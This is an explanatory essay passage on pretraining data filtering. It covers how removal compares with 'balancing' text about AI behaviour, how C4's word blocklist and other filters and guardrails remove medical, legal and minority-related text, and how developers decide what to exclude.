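*Alignment Pretraining* lets us compare two remedies directly. Removal takes out text about a topic, and balancing keeps that text but adds different accounts. This table gives the reduction in bad choices, in percentage points, compared with the model trained on ordinary text.

| Remedy | Matched questions | Textbook questions | Matched questions after post-training |
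|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 14 | 18 | 4 |
| Balancing | 36 | 34 | 22 |
| Both | 41 | 36 | 19 |

Balancing worked much better than removal, and combining the two brought little or no further benefit. This is likely because removal leaves a model with few examples of what an AI should do, while the documents added for balance show an AI considering a bad action and explaining why it chose a good one. The same explanation fits Maini and colleagues' finding that models did worse when trained only on safe text.

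The comparison favored balancing, however, because the researchers wrote the added documents for the situations in the test, whereas the filter was a crude list of words. The weak results from the rewritten novels suggest that balancing would lose much of its advantage if the added text were less specific. Balancing also seemed to reduce general ability slightly more than removal did. The average score on seven standard tests was 49% for the ordinary model, 48% after removal and 45% after balancing, though some of this difference could be chance.

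Balancing in this sense changes how a corpus portrays a topic, but it also increases the topic's share. Adding a million accounts of well-behaved AIs would increase the amount of text about AI, just as adding hopeful stories about murder investigations would increase the amount about murder. To correct the gap in coverage between murder and heart disease, a developer would need to add text about heart disease instead. No experiment has tested whether that changes which stories a model picks.

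## What content filters remove by mistake

A filter designed to remove harmful text also changes which subjects and people a corpus covers. The best-documented case is C4, the web corpus that several of the experiments above used as ordinary or clean text. Google engineers made it from one month of Common Crawl and deleted every page, however long, that contained even one word from a blocklist of more than 400.

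In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published versions of C4 made with and without the blocklist. The last row and last column of this table follow from their counts.

| Version | Pages | Tokens | Tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | about 500 |
| With the blocklist | 365 million | 156 billion | about 430 |
| Removed | 30 million | 42 billion | about 1,400 |

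The list removed less than 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. It is therefore more likely to remove a court judgment than a product description.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 31% of the pages were in groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

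C4's blocklist also removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. These figures are less certain than the page counts because the software that identified the dialects was trained on tweets. The comparison also didn't control for subject matter, so explicit song lyrics, for example, could account for part of the gap. The blocklist isn't the main reason C4 contains so little African American English, which made up 0.07% of the pages after filtering and, judging by the removal rates, only about 0.11% before.

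Among the identity terms the researchers checked, words for sexual orientation were the most strongly associated with removal. In a small sample of removed pages that they read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or nonsexual, and discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage. The rest were the kind of page the list was meant to catch.

### A list made for search suggestions

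The blocklist came from Shutterstock, a stock photo company that wanted to keep embarrassing words out of its search suggestions. *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* says that the choice of words is subjective and was guided by the question "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That question makes sense for a search box, since users can still type "sex" themselves. But a model trained on a corpus that leaves out every page with that word misses much of what people have written about contraception.

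In an interview for Orr's *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, a C4 creator explained why the team used a ready-made exclusion list. None of the nine engineers was responsible for the dataset, and they didn't want to impose their own views of good web content. Google also wouldn't have let them release a list of their own. They considered the ready-made one "the best bad option". Using it meant they didn't have to define harmful content themselves, but they adopted a definition that other people had written for another purpose.

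A word-list filter checks only whether a word appears, regardless of who wrote it or why. A supervisor who insults an employee with a slur uses the word, while a judge who quotes the insult in a ruling only mentions it. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) point out in *Pile of Law*, a study of what developers could learn from legal rules, that such a filter treats the two alike. Modern court documents contain slurs mostly in quotations, because professional rules forbid lawyers and judges to use them.

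A word list that removes pornographic sites can also remove a woman's account of being raped, because she may need many of the same words. Some listed words are harmless in context. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, found that "bitch" in one collection of historical newspapers always meant a female dog or other animal.

### Two students and seven systems

Trained classifiers could in principle do better than a word list. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) compared four pretraining filters with three guardrails, which are models that check requests and answers while people use a chatbot. Two filters were word lists, one from Shutterstock and one of slurs from Hatebase. The other two were classifiers, one used for an open corpus called Dolma and the other HateBERT, which was trained on banned Reddit forums.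 The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and an academic model called MD-Judge.

The researchers ran all seven on Common Crawl sentences that mentioned people's gender or origin. Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences. They decided whether to remove each one and could also describe any harm that keeping or removing it might cause. This table gives some of the results.

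| Sentence | Filters | Guardrails | An annotator's concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to examine a wart | Dolma flags it | Qwen3Guard calls it controversial | Removal loses health information |
| Claim that Democrats use asylum to gain voters | None flags it | All flag it | Removal loses a political view |
| Escort's advertisement | None flags it | Two flag it, Qwen3Guard calls it controversial | Keeping it sexualizes people by race |
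| Advertisement for "camgirls" | None flags it | All flag it | Keeping it objectifies sex workers |
| Advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad | None flags it | All flag it | Removal makes sex workers less visible |

The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged. These percentages don't measure how often the systems are wrong across a whole corpus, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. A sentence that looks harmless can also come from a harmful page.

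The students themselves agreed on 85% of their decisions, which sounds better than it is. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, so a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The students' kappa was 0.46, which implies that they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance, because both wanted to keep most sentences.

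The automated systems often disagreed too. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard's was only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. Shutterstock's list agreed moderately with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard (about 0.50 each), while the other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail.

Stranisci and colleagues also conclude that the filters flag sentences about marginalized groups too often. For example, Shutterstock's list flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people (people who aren't transgender). The study's support for this conclusion is weak because it describes these rates as shares of the sentences that at least one filter had flagged, not of all sentences.

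Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. Filters flag 10 sentences about the first group, 8 because of the list, and 100 about the second, 50 because of the list. By the audit's measure, the list's rate is 80% for the first group and 50% for the second, even though it flagged over six times as many sentences about the second. The published rates also don't fit the description. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four filters' rates for a group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender people they add up to about 77%.

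### Which people disappear

An earlier study with a clearer baseline found smaller differences. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) used Wikidata and Wikipedia to build a database of 10.8 million people that included their gender and origin. They looked for these people in five samples of Common Crawl, found about 128,000 mentions per sample, and counted how many each of seven filters removed. Their "post-colonial" category covers people with origins outside the West and minorities such as African Americans.

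The table shows four of the filters. The last column, calculated from their results, gives women's share of the mentions left after filtering. Before filtering, that share was 21.5%.

| Filter | Western men removed | Post-colonial men removed | Western women removed | Post-colonial women removed | Women's share afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
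| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Similarity to WebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

Both harm filters removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men, but they removed so little that women's overall share hardly changed. Part of the difference in rates reflects pornography, since pornographic actor was the most commonly removed occupation among Western women. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that such removals aren't necessarily bad. The two quality filters had a larger effect and raised women's share.

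The study can't show how harm filters affect people without a Wikipedia page, such as the author of a blog post about surviving abuse. It also had no independent measure of how much harm a filter removes, so the researchers tested the quality filters by counting how many sentences flagged by the harm filters passed. The WebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of the flagged ones, so it can't replace a harm filter. But a flag is a poor measure of harm if people would keep most flagged sentences. The harm filters also often flagged different sentences. Only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged were also flagged by profanity-check, another of the filters.

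### Ways to lose less

One remedy is a classifier that uses context. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) separated "toxic" pages, which promote harm, from "topical" ones, which report or discuss it. They prompted GPT-4o to label three million web pages, then trained a smaller model, HarmFormer, to predict the labels.

By their count, 3.5% of pages in FineWeb discussed hate or violence and 0.3% promoted them, so a filter based on subject alone would remove about twelve pages of discussion for each harmful one.

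HarmFormer was worst at making this distinction for hate and violence. It found only 44% of the pages that GPT-4o had labeled toxic in that category, and 41% of the pages it flagged were false alarms. For sexual content, it found 88%, and only 8% of its flags were false alarms. Across all categories, most false alarms were pages that simply reported an incident. A filter like this could remove murder reports by mistake, even though its designers wanted to keep them. Mendu and colleagues hadn't yet trained a language model on the filtered text.

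Down-weighting, or sampling a topic's pages less often, is gentler than deletion. Crime and law made up 3.1% of WebOrganizer's sample before quality filtering. Sampling those pages at a quarter of the normal rate would reduce the share to about 0.8%. The training data would still include some testimony and court reports, but also some of the abuse. Nobody seems to have tested down-weighting harmful subjects. The closest tested alternative is keeping and tagging harmful passages, as Maini and colleagues did. Li and colleagues compared their steering method with two earlier methods that label each training sentence with its toxicity, and found that steering reduced toxicity with less loss of general ability.

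Maini and colleagues also tested rewriting in their safety experiments. Arnett and colleagues proposed a version for books and newspapers, mostly from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, in which a language model adds a content warning to mildly toxic texts and rewrites the most toxic ones. Arnett and colleagues released the tools but reported no results from a model trained on the rewritten text. When a text is almost entirely bigotry, their system turns it into an argument against bigotry. A model trained on enough of these texts might portray nineteenth-century newspapers as much more tolerant than they were.

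Developers can also publish the text they removed. Dodge and colleagues could measure the blocklist's effects only because they had a version of C4 made without it, and they recommend that other developers document excluded text. Publishing this text doesn't by itself improve a filter, and it makes abusive text easier to find. A developer worried about that could publish removal rates by subject and group instead. Waiting to document removals is risky because the record of where each text came from is usually lost during filtering, according to *BLOOM* (2022), a paper on an open multilingual model.

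### Who decides what is unethical

Even with better classifiers, someone has to decide which topics are unethical, and that decision determines what a model knows about war, crime, sex and abuse. If a developer removes descriptions of torture, the model may be less useful to a torturer, but also to a historian or a lawyer representing a refugee.

Supporters of removal argue that models learn to reproduce what they are trained on. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, found hate speech and sexually explicit text in Common Crawl even after filtering and called for more careful curation. Mendu and colleagues gave six pretrained models the beginnings of toxic passages, and the models' continuations were toxic 76% of the time. Arnett and colleagues argue that safety has to start with data filtering for downloadable models, because their developers can't block requests. Removal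 may also do little harm to general quality. Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering out unsafe images didn't noticeably reduce the quality of a generator's pictures, although a quality score might not reveal a missing subject.

Dodge and colleagues argue against blocklists because models trained without text by and about minorities will work less well for those groups. Li and colleagues give another reason to keep some abusive text. Their models got steadily better at recognizing toxic language, which a model needs to do to moderate a forum, as the share of 4chan posts in the training data increased. A moderate share also improved scores on exam questions.

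Henderson and colleagues suggest borrowing standards from the courts, which have long had to decide when to print offensive words. Developers would remove slurs used as insults and keep those quoted for a reason. One difficulty was that some models could process only 512 tokens at a time, so a long quotation might reach the model without the surrounding explanation. Models can now process much longer texts, which makes the courts' approach more practical. But it also gives judges and legislators a lot of influence over what counts as offensive, and Henderson and colleagues don't claim that legal rules are ideal.

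Developers mostly decide in private what to filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to describe filters only in general terms, without the code needed to reproduce them. Reflection AI, for example, reports that it removed "not safe for work" content from Beam's training data and plans to add detection for individual harms, but gives no detailed definition. "Not safe for work" originally described what people shouldn't open in an office, so it is a poor guide to what a model should know, as is a list made for search suggestions.

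Stranisci and colleagues want developers to consult the groups that filters affect. These groups know things that engineers don't, such as which slurs they have reclaimed. But consulting them wouldn't always settle what to filter. Some sex workers might want a model to learn from the Hyderabad advertisement because it shows their work as an ordinary occupation, while others might object to it for the same reason that an annotator objected to the advertisement for camgirls.
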